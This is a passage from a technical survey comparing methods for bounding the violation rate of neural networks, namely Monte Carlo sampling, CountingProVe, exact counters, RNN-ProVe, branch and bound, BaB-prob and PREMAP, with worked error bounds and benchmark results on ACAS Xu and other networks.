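| 1 | 106,000 | 0.05 s | 1,060 | 6 hours |
| 0.1 | 10.6 million | 5 s | 10,600 | 2.5 days |
| 0.01 | 1.06 billion | 9 minutes | 106,000 | 25 days |

If these trends continued, the costs would be equal at a width of about 0.0000024 points, where either method would take nearly 300 years.

In practice the order would not reverse even there, because sampling errors in the medians widen CountingProVe's interval, and this extra width shrinks only with the square root of $m$. On Model_2_56, it is roughly 1.4 points with 1.5 million samples per median, by the earlier calculation. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take about 290 million samples per median, while plain Monte Carlo needs 10.6 million samples in total for an interval 0.1 points wide. To catch up, CountingProVe would need a way to balance the cuts with much less sampling.

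At very high precision, the main competitor to Monte Carlo is the exact counter. The faster version of the exact counter took 8 hours and 46 minutes on network 4_3. In that time, the M2 could draw about 63 billion samples, which would give a Hoeffding interval about 0.0013 percentage points wide. For a narrower interval, exact counting is probably better if the network is small enough for the counter to finish.

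### Rare violations

If none of the $n$ samples is unsafe, the calculation that ε-ProVe uses for a single box also works for the whole region. With confidence $1-\delta$, the violation rate is at most

$$1-\delta^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

If a million random samples are all safe, then with 99% confidence at most 4.6 inputs in a million are unsafe. More safe samples lower this limit but never bring it to zero. A single unsafe sample proves that violations exist, but proving that there are none requires a complete verifier.

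Marzari and colleagues argue in the follow-up that sampling is not good enough for safety-critical robots because it can miss very small violation rates. They tested a network with three inputs and two hidden layers of 32 nodes. A million random samples contained no violations, and they reported the sampled rate as 0%. Their exact counter gave a rate of 0.00012%, or 1.2 in a million.

At this rate, a million samples contain no violations about 30% of the time, so finding none is unsurprising. The mistake is reporting 0% without an interval. The correct 99% interval is 0 to 4.6 in a million, which contains the true rate. A 99% chance of finding at least one violation would have required 3.8 million samples, or about two seconds on the M2.

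The test supports using the exact counter, but Marzari and colleagues also take it as a reason to develop CountingProVe, which also finds violations by uniform sampling. If CountingProVe had run on this network with 1.5 million draws per median, it would have had a 17% chance of finding no violations before the first cut, in which case it would have cut at random. If the violations are close together, a random cut almost always leaves them all on one side, and the coin discards that side half the time. About 8% of descents would therefore lose every violation at the first cut and return an estimate of zero. The chance that none of the 350 descents does so is about $10^{-13}$, so the lower bound would almost certainly be zero.

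Both of CountingProVe's bounds would still be valid, but with β = 0.02 the upper bound would normally be at least 1.38%, which is 3,000 times the upper bound plain Monte Carlo gives when a million samples are all safe.

A better way of finding violations would change the lower bound considerably. With balanced cuts, CountingProVe's lower bound is a fixed percentage below the true rate, however small that rate is. Setting β to 0.152 and running 44 descents is enough to get a bound 10% below the true rate at 99% confidence, whether the rate is one in a hundred or one in a billion. To get a lower bound this close to a rate of one in a billion, plain Monte Carlo would need roughly 540 billion samples, which would take about three days on the M2, and for a rate of one in a trillion it would take more than eight years.

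The search method would have to find violations from all parts of the unsafe set in roughly the right proportions. A complete verifier can find a violation that random sampling would practically never hit, but it returns the first one it reaches. If it kept returning violations from the same part of the set, the cuts would be unbalanced and the bound could still be close to zero.

Better search would not improve the upper bound, which depends on the count of safe inputs and on β. When violations are rare, it makes sense to take the lower bound from the improved CountingProVe and the upper bound from plain sampling, each with failure probability δ/2. Another approach is to prove most of the region safe first and sample only the remainder, where violations make up a larger share.

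### Sampling the memory of a recurrent network

The networks so far respond only to their current input. A recurrent network also has a hidden state, a memory that it updates at every step. This helps an agent that sees only part of its surroundings, but it complicates counting because the same observation can lead to different actions depending on earlier inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) introduces RNN-ProVe, a method that fixes the situation and the observation, then estimates the share of possible hidden states that lead to an undesired action.

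Most hidden states can't arise from any sequence of events, so drawing them uniformly would give the wrong answer. RNN-ProVe therefore learns which states can arise.

1. While the agent trains, record each situation together with the agent's hidden state at that moment.
2. Use these records to train a classifier that predicts whether a given hidden state can occur in a given situation.
3. Draw hidden states uniformly and keep those that the classifier accepts.
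4. Run the agent's network on each accepted state and report the share that lead to the undesired action.

The error has three parts: the classifier's measured error rate $\hat e$, the uncertainty in that measurement, and the sampling error in the violation rate. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the last two. If they may be at most $\epsilon_{\mathrm{clf}}$ and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ver}}$, with failure probabilities $\delta_{\mathrm{clf}}$ and $\delta_{\mathrm{ver}}$, the numbers of classifier tests $M$ and accepted states $N$ must satisfy

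$$M\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta_{\mathrm{clf}})}{2\epsilon_{\mathrm{clf}}^2},\qquad N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta_{\mathrm{ver}})}{2\epsilon_{\mathrm{ver}}^2}.$$

In the paper's example, the total error is 5% at 99.9% confidence. The classifier is wrong 1% of the time, which leaves 2% for each of the other two parts, and each has a failure probability of 0.0005. The formula gives $\ln(4000)/0.0008$, or 10,368 samples for each part. The paper mistakenly prints $\ln(2000)$ in the formula, which would give 9,502. Its stated result of about 10,362 is nearly right because it comes from rounding $\ln(4000)$ to 8.29.

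Marzari and Marchesini tested two tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a grid with obstacles while seeing only the neighbouring cells, and the undesired action is moving into an obstacle. In the second, two agents must push a large box together, and the undesired action is failing to push when in front of it. They compared RNN-ProVe with an existing verification method, which they adapted to calculate the violation rate without sampling, and with drawing hidden states uniformly without the classifier. The RNN-ProVe results use 99% confidence and a million candidate states before filtering.

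| Task | Calculated rate | Uniform sampling | RNN-ProVe | Stated error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 1.44% in 223 s | 23.87% | 1.42% in 0.03 s | 1.0 |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% in 0.02 s | 1.05 |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | none after 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% in 0.02 s | 2.61 |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | not available | not reported | 1.18% in 0.02 s | 1.76 |
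| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | not available | not reported | 1.73% in 0.05 s | 2.12 |

On the smallest grid, uniform sampling gives a violation rate about 17 times too high because it draws from all hidden states, including impossible ones. The Monte Carlo estimate is correct for that set of states, and an exact count over the same set would be just as misleading.

In the last three rows, the stated error is larger than the estimate, so the true rate could be zero. Part of the reason is that Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound at low rates. For the 127,359 states the classifier accepted on the 4 × 4 grid, it gives a sampling error of 0.49 points, while a binomial interval would give about 0.09. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations would require large samples, and suggest checking every possible hidden state when there are few enough.

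The classifier causes a more serious problem. The theorem bounds the error in the unsafe share of all hidden states, but the table gives the unsafe share of only the accepted ones. On the 16 × 16 grid, the classifier accepted only 12.7% of the candidates and had a measured error rate of 1.64%. If it is wrong equally often on uniformly drawn states, up to 12.9% of the states it accepts could be impossible. The classifier alone could then shift the reported rate of 0.79% by up to 12.9 points, compared with the theorem's bound of 1.64 points. Sampling more hidden states would not reduce this error.

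The actual error may be much smaller. On the 4 × 4 grid, Marzari and Marchesini could determine exactly which hidden states were possible. The calculated rate was 1.44% using those states and 1.43% using the classifier.

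## Proving most of the domain and sampling or bounding the rest

CountingProVe picks a small box at random and uses a verifier only inside it. One can instead run the verifier first, prove as many large boxes safe or unsafe as time allows, and then sample only from the remainder. The sizes of the proved boxes give guaranteed bounds on the violation rate before any sampling, and the samples can narrow those bounds.

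### Combining a proved part with a sampled one

Suppose a verifier has proved that a share $a$ of the region is safe and a share $b$ is unsafe, which leaves a share $u=1-a-b$ undecided. The true violation rate then lies between $b$, if the undecided part is entirely safe, and $b+u$, if it is entirely unsafe.

In the earlier row of 16 cells, cells 1, 2, 4, 6, 7 and 12 are unsafe. A verifier that checks neighbouring cells in pairs proves cells 9–10 and 13–16 safe and cells 1–2 unsafe. The other eight cells are in pairs with one safe and one unsafe cell, so these proofs bound the unsafe rate between 2/16 and 10/16.

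Let $p$ be the unsafe share of the undecided part. Then

$$\mathrm{VR}=b+u\,p .$$

In the example, $p$ is 4/8 and the rate is 6/16. Only $p$ is unknown, so it makes sense to sample only the undecided part. To draw a point from it, pick an undecided box with probability proportional to its size, then pick a point uniformly inside that box. With $n$ such points, Hoeffding's inequality puts the estimate within

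$$u\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true rate with confidence $1-\delta$. If 5% of the region is undecided, 10,000 samples give a 99% interval of ±0.08 percentage points. The same samples spread over the whole region give ±1.63 points, and matching ±0.08 would take 4 million of them.

Proof helps because it removes one of the two sources of error in plain sampling. A plain sample may contain too many points from the unsafe boxes or too few, even though the verifier knows the exact size of those boxes. Using the known sizes leaves only the error in $p$, which counts for a fraction $u$ of its size. The variances of the two estimates are

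$$\frac{\mathrm{VR}(1-\mathrm{VR})}{n}\quad\text{for plain sampling and}\quad\frac{u^2\,p(1-p)}{n}\quad\text{with a proved part.}$$

When violations are uncommon, the proof reduces the number of samples by less than Hoeffding's inequality implies, because plain sampling is then already fairly precise. With $u=5\%$, $b=0$ and $p=30\%$, the violation rate is 1.5% and the reduction is a factor of 28, compared with 400 from Hoeffding's inequality.

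Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and each undecided box can be its own stratum. If two undecided boxes of equal size are 90% and 10% unsafe, drawing exactly half the points from each reduces the variance by a further 64%. The Hoeffding bound still holds, since it doesn't require the points to come from the same distribution.

The guaranteed limits also bound the error from an unlucky sample. With $u=5\%$, the estimate is never off by more than five percentage points, even in the one run in a hundred when the 99% interval is wrong.

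### From programs to networks

FairSquare, a 2017 tool for checking whether decision-making programs are fair, already bounded probabilities in this way. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025), it cuts the input space into boxes and adds up their probabilities. It chooses where to cut next using a solver for logical formulas with arithmetic, which is slow.

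Hayes Converse and colleagues introduced SpaceScanner for neural networks in 2020. It uses concolic execution, a software-testing technique that runs a program on a concrete input and records the condition behind every branch the program takes. All inputs that meet the same conditions follow the same path. In a ReLU network, the branches are the states of the nodes, so each path corresponds to one of the network's linear regions, which is a polytope (a region with flat faces).

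Boetius and colleagues replaced these searches with the fast bounds that modern verifiers use. They repeated Converse's experiment, which measures how often an ACAS Xu network gives each of its five advisories when two of the inputs vary slightly around a reference point. They used 25 reference points, which gave 125 problems. Their method narrowed each probability to within 0.1 percentage points in 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for SpaceScanner on a better computer. The two experiments used different reference points because the training data for ACAS Xu is not public.

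### Bounds that tighten as boxes split

The method of Boetius and colleagues keeps a list of undecided boxes, which at first contains only the whole region, and repeats four steps.

1. Take the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Use CROWN to bound the network's safety margin over each box. The margin is positive for safe outputs and negative for unsafe ones.
3. If the bounds prove a box safe or unsafe, add its probability to $a$ or $b$ and remove it from the list.
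4. Cut every other box in half, along the input for which a quick calculation predicts the best new bounds.

The lower limit $b$ can only rise and the upper limit $b+u$ can only fall. A box that CROWN can't decide stays counted in $u$.

The method accepts any input distribution, uniform or not, for which the probability of a box is easy to calculate. It handles correlated normal inputs by adding a linear layer in front of the network. A user who knows how often each situation occurs can therefore bound the probability of failure in use.

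FairSquare's benchmark tests whether a network predicts high salaries for women at least 85% as often as for men. Boetius and colleagues solved all 18 problems. On the 14 that FairSquare also solved within 15 minutes, their median time was 4 seconds and FairSquare's was 44 seconds. The choice of input distribution can change whether a network counts as fair. The benchmark's distributions include negative ages, and when Boetius and colleagues removed such values, one of the three networks turned out to be unfair under two of the three distributions.

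The next table shows the limits for property φ2 on three ACAS Xu networks. The last column gives the rates and running times from ProVe_SLR, the faster exact counter mentioned earlier.

| ACAS Xu network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | ProVe_SLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4_3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% in 8 h 46 min |
| 4_9 | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% in 12 h 21 min |
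| 5_8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% in 4 h 35 min |

Boetius and colleagues used a four-core processor from 2013 with no graphics card, while ProVe_SLR ran on an Nvidia RTX 4070 Ti. After one minute, the interval for each network holds with certainty and is already narrower than the one CountingProVe produced in about four hours.

### Why proof slows down

As with the exact counter, most of the work goes into boxes on the border. If there are $d$ inputs and these boxes have sides of length $h$, the number of boxes is proportional to $1/h^{d-1}$ and their total volume is proportional to $h$. Halving $u$ therefore requires halving $h$, which takes about $2^{d-1}$ times as many boxes.

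With five inputs, halving $u$ takes 16 times the work, so going from one minute to one hour should shrink $u$ by a factor of $60^{1/4}$, or 2.8. The measured factors for networks 4_3 and 5_8 are 2.7 and 2.6. For network 4_9 the factor is 7.4, perhaps because its border is small and much of what was undecided after one minute was safe.

With 22 inputs, halving $u$ would take about two million times as much work. For a large region with many inputs, $u$ therefore stays close to one, and the time spent on proof is wasted. Even at $u=90\%$, Hoeffding's inequality requires only 19% fewer samples than for the whole region.

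The upper and lower limits on the unsafe share can also stay far apart when a network has only five inputs. After an hour on two harder ACAS Xu properties, φ7 and φ8, the upper limits were still 30.45% and 15.23%, and both lower limits were zero. Taking 10,000 samples from each undecided part would give 99% intervals of ±0.50 and ±0.25 percentage points.

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples, however many inputs the network has. If the border estimate holds, the best way to split a fixed amount of time is to spend $2/(d+1)$ of it on proof and the rest on sampling, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With five inputs, one third of the time goes to proof.

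After one minute of proof on network 4_3, 1.65% of the region is undecided and about half of that is unsafe, so each sample from the undecided part adds as much precision as about 207 plain samples. But the Apple M2 in the earlier experiments could draw about 120 million plain samples in that minute, enough for an interval of ±0.003 percentage points. If a wider interval is good enough, plain sampling finishes before the proof phase ends.

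Proof helps more when violations are rare. For network 3_3, which has none, the upper limit on the violation rate after one minute is 0.84%. If a million samples from the undecided part were then all safe, the violation rate would be at most 0.04 in a million with 99% confidence, compared with 4.6 in a million for plain sampling. Even so, a complete verifier is the better choice for this network because it needed only 74 seconds.

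Boetius and colleagues prove that their limits converge to the true probability if the border has probability zero and the cutting rule eventually cuts every input. The rule they used in the experiments doesn't guarantee this. A variant that regularly cuts the longest side does guarantee it, and it performed about as well. Their calculation ignores rounding errors, so the limits are certain only in exact arithmetic.

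### Certain limits compared with ε-ProVe

Boetius and colleagues ran ε-ProVe on the same computer for all 36 ACAS Xu networks to which φ2 applies. Within a minute, their own method gave a lower upper limit than ε-ProVe for 16 networks, and it was also faster for 13 of these. ε-ProVe gave the lower limit for the other 20.

This comparison favours ε-ProVe because its figures appear to omit the purity correction. For four networks, the printed upper bound after one second is 0.00%, evidently because ε-ProVe returned the whole region as a single safe box. The corrected bound for such a box is 0.5%. If we apply the correction to all 36 networks, the certain limits after one minute are lower than the corrected bounds for 27 of them.

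The paper also says that ten seconds are enough to beat ε-ProVe on two of the three networks in the table above. This is true for one set of ε-ProVe results, where the upper bounds are 3.61% for 4_3 and 4.52% for 5_8. In the comparison of all 36 networks, those bounds are 2.43% and 3.38%, and ten seconds are not enough for any of the three. The paper doesn't explain why the two sets of results differ.

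### The exact counter on a graphics card

ProVe_SLR also cuts boxes in half, but it checks all boxes at the same depth of the tree in parallel. Like CROWN, it bounds each node with two linear functions of the inputs. It replaces an undecided ReLU with two parallel lines (symbolic linear relaxation, hence "SLR"). The linear functions give tighter bounds than simple interval arithmetic, which keeps only the node's smallest and largest values without tracking how they depend on the inputs. With tighter bounds, fewer boxes need another cut.

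The method needs more memory because it stores $2mk$ numbers for each box instead of $2m$, where $m$ is the number of nodes in the widest layer and $k$ is the number of inputs. That is 500 numbers for an ACAS Xu network, but 1.6 million for an image network with 784 inputs and layers of 1,024 nodes. Even on the small networks, ProVe_SLR had to write partial results to disk, which accounts for much of its running time.

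Counting took 3 hours 12 minutes to 4 hours 20 minutes for the robot networks with nine inputs, and 5 hours 41 minutes with 13. These times are similar to those for ACAS Xu, despite the extra inputs, probably because the property for the nine-input networks lets seven of the inputs vary by at most 0.05, so most of the cutting happens along the other two. Marzari and colleagues report an average time saving of 64.3% on ACAS Xu. The real saving is larger, because they calculated this figure as if the older counter had finished after 24 hours, when it had run out of time.

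The paper's rates are "exact" only down to some smallest size or precision, which it doesn't give. With continuous inputs and a slanted border, the program would otherwise keep splitting forever. The rates do all fall within the one-hour bounds of Boetius and colleagues.

ProVe_SLR reports only a final rate, although it could easily report limits as it runs. Boxes at the same depth are all the same size, so working level by level processes the largest boxes first. After any level, the boxes proved unsafe give $b$ and the boxes still to be processed give $u$.

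### Cutting along the border

Halving a box does not take into account where the border between safe and unsafe inputs runs, so *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* uses samples to find it. The method takes the undecided box with the highest probability and draws half its points from the input distribution and half uniformly. If some are safe and others unsafe, it discards most of those whose outputs are far from the safety limit and draws replacements. It then fits a regression tree whose cuts each separate high safety margins from low ones, with a penalty that depends on how spread out the points are along the input being cut. CROWN checks the resulting boxes, and the process repeats until the total probability of the undecided boxes is below a chosen threshold.

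The samples only determine where to cut, so a bad sample slows the method but can't make the limits wrong. In tests that included ACAS Xu and a controller for landing a rocket, the method was up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound. However, the proof that it always finishes relies on the usual argument for branch and bound without showing that the trees eventually cut every input.

### Splitting on neurons

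Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, avoid cutting the inputs altogether. Their method splits a problem on the sign of the weighted sum $y$ that enters one ReLU node. One branch covers the inputs for which $y\ge0$ and the other those for which $y<0$, and in each branch that ReLU is linear. Let $f$ be the safety margin, and let a bar below or above a symbol mark its linear lower or upper bound. For the branch with $y\ge0$,

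$$\Pr[\underline f>0,\ \underline y\ge0]\;\le\;\Pr[f>0,\ y\ge0]\;\le\;\Pr[\overline f>0,\ \overline y\ge0].$$

Adding these limits over all branches gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that the network is safe. The method then splits the branch with the largest gap between its limits. Once no ReLU in a branch can change state, the linear bounds are exact and the branch's two limits are equal. A network has finitely many ReLUs, so the method reaches the exact probability after a finite number of splits, whereas cutting boxes along a slanted border only gets closer to it.

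One version always splits a node in the earliest layer that still has undecided nodes. The other starts with the nodes expected to improve the output bound most, and skips any node whose linear bounds have opposite signs on more than 1% of the inputs. The first version was better on fully connected networks for images, and the second was better on convolutional ones, where it needed up to a hundred times fewer splits.

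Wang and Tsiotras asked whether a network is safe with probability at least 95% when normally distributed noise affects its input. The table shows the share of problems each method solved within two minutes. One of the methods, PROVEN, calculates linear bounds once and never splits.

| Networks | Inputs | PROVEN | Boetius and colleagues | BaB-prob, earliest layer | BaB-prob, largest improvement |
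|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| Small controllers (cersyve) | 2–5 | 0% | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Text classifiers (safenlp) | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Handwritten digits (relusplitter) | 784 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Colour photographs (cifar100) | 3,072 | 49.0% | 7.0% | 52.0% | 57.0% |

On the digit networks, splitting the inputs solved no more problems than not splitting. The method of Boetius and colleagues is designed for large batches, but it processed only eight boxes at a time in most of these tests, and four on the photographs. Larger batches would help, but not enough, because the computation doubles with every additional input.

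Splitting on neurons works with 784 inputs because the noise is small, so few ReLU nodes can change state. In a region as large as the one for φ2, many more nodes can. These results therefore don't show that BaB-prob could count violations over the whole domain of an image network.

The limits are not certain in these experiments either. Each branch is a polytope, and no simple formula gives the probability of a polytope under a high-dimensional distribution, so Wang and Tsiotras estimated each branch's probability from 100,000 samples. They report more than 99.99% confidence for over 99.5% of the solved problems. The confidence calculation treats estimated variances as the true ones, and the program keeps running until the confidence is high enough, so it has repeated chances to stop on an estimate that passes by chance.

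Plain Monte Carlo would be simpler for many of these problems. If at least 95.68% of 100,000 random inputs are safe, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability that an input is safe is at least 95%, with 99.99% confidence. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool to find the reference answers for their smallest networks. BaB-prob's advantage over sampling would come from calculating the branch probabilities exactly.

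### PREMAP: proved polytopes with estimated coverage

PREMAP, which appeared earlier in the comparison with RF-ProVe, lists parts of a target set, such as the safe inputs. Like CROWN, it finds a linear function that is never above the network's safety margin on a given box:

$$c^{\top}x+e\;\le\;f(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the box.}$$

Wherever the left side is positive, the margin is positive too, so all of these points are certain to be safe. They form a polytope, the part of the box on one side of a hyperplane. A method that only accepts whole boxes can't accept any part of a box on the border until it has split the box many times. PREMAP can keep most of such a box immediately, and it splits further where the polytopes still miss too much of the target set.

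Suppose that 1,000 random points are safe and 900 of them lie in the polytopes. The estimated coverage is then 90%, with a 99% binomial interval of roughly 87% to 92%. Only the coverage is uncertain, since every point in the polytopes is certain to be safe. As with RF-ProVe, a fresh sample drawn after the run gives a less biased estimate.

Treating the polytopes as the proved share $a$ and sampling only the points outside them requires the exact size of the undecided part, because the formula $b+u\,p$ uses it. Calculating the volume of a polytope exactly is practical only with few inputs. If the size is instead estimated from random points in the whole region, the result has the same error as plain Monte Carlo. The polytopes then save some runs of the network, since points inside them need no check, but they don't make the interval narrower.

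### Stopping early

The methods differ in what a user can claim if time runs out.

| Method | Valid claim after stopping early |
|---|---|
| Branch and bound on boxes | The rate is certainly between $b$ and $b+u$ |
| The same, then sampling | A narrower interval with confidence $1-\delta$, inside certain limits |
| ProVe_SLR | None as published; certain limits if it saved $b$ and $u$ |
| BaB-prob with sampled probabilities | An interval with a stated confidence |
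| PREMAP | Every listed polytope is certainly in the target set; coverage is an estimate |
| ε-ProVe | With confidence $1-\delta$, every returned box has the stated purity |
| CountingProVe | A bound with lower confidence or a larger tolerance |
| Plain Monte Carlo | An interval that is wider because there are fewer samples |

If CountingProVe stops after 100 of 350 repetitions with β = 0.02, the confidence for each end of the interval falls from 99.2% to 75%. Raising β to 0.07 restores the confidence, but the interval is then at least 4.7 percentage points wide.

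Limits that hold with certainty also let the user decide when to stop based on the results so far. Someone who needs the violation rate to be below 2% can stop as soon as $b+u$ drops below 2%, without making the claim any less certain. With random samples, stopping at the first good result raises the chance of a false claim. When combining the two methods, the user can therefore end the proof phase at any time, but must then fix the number of samples before drawing the first one.
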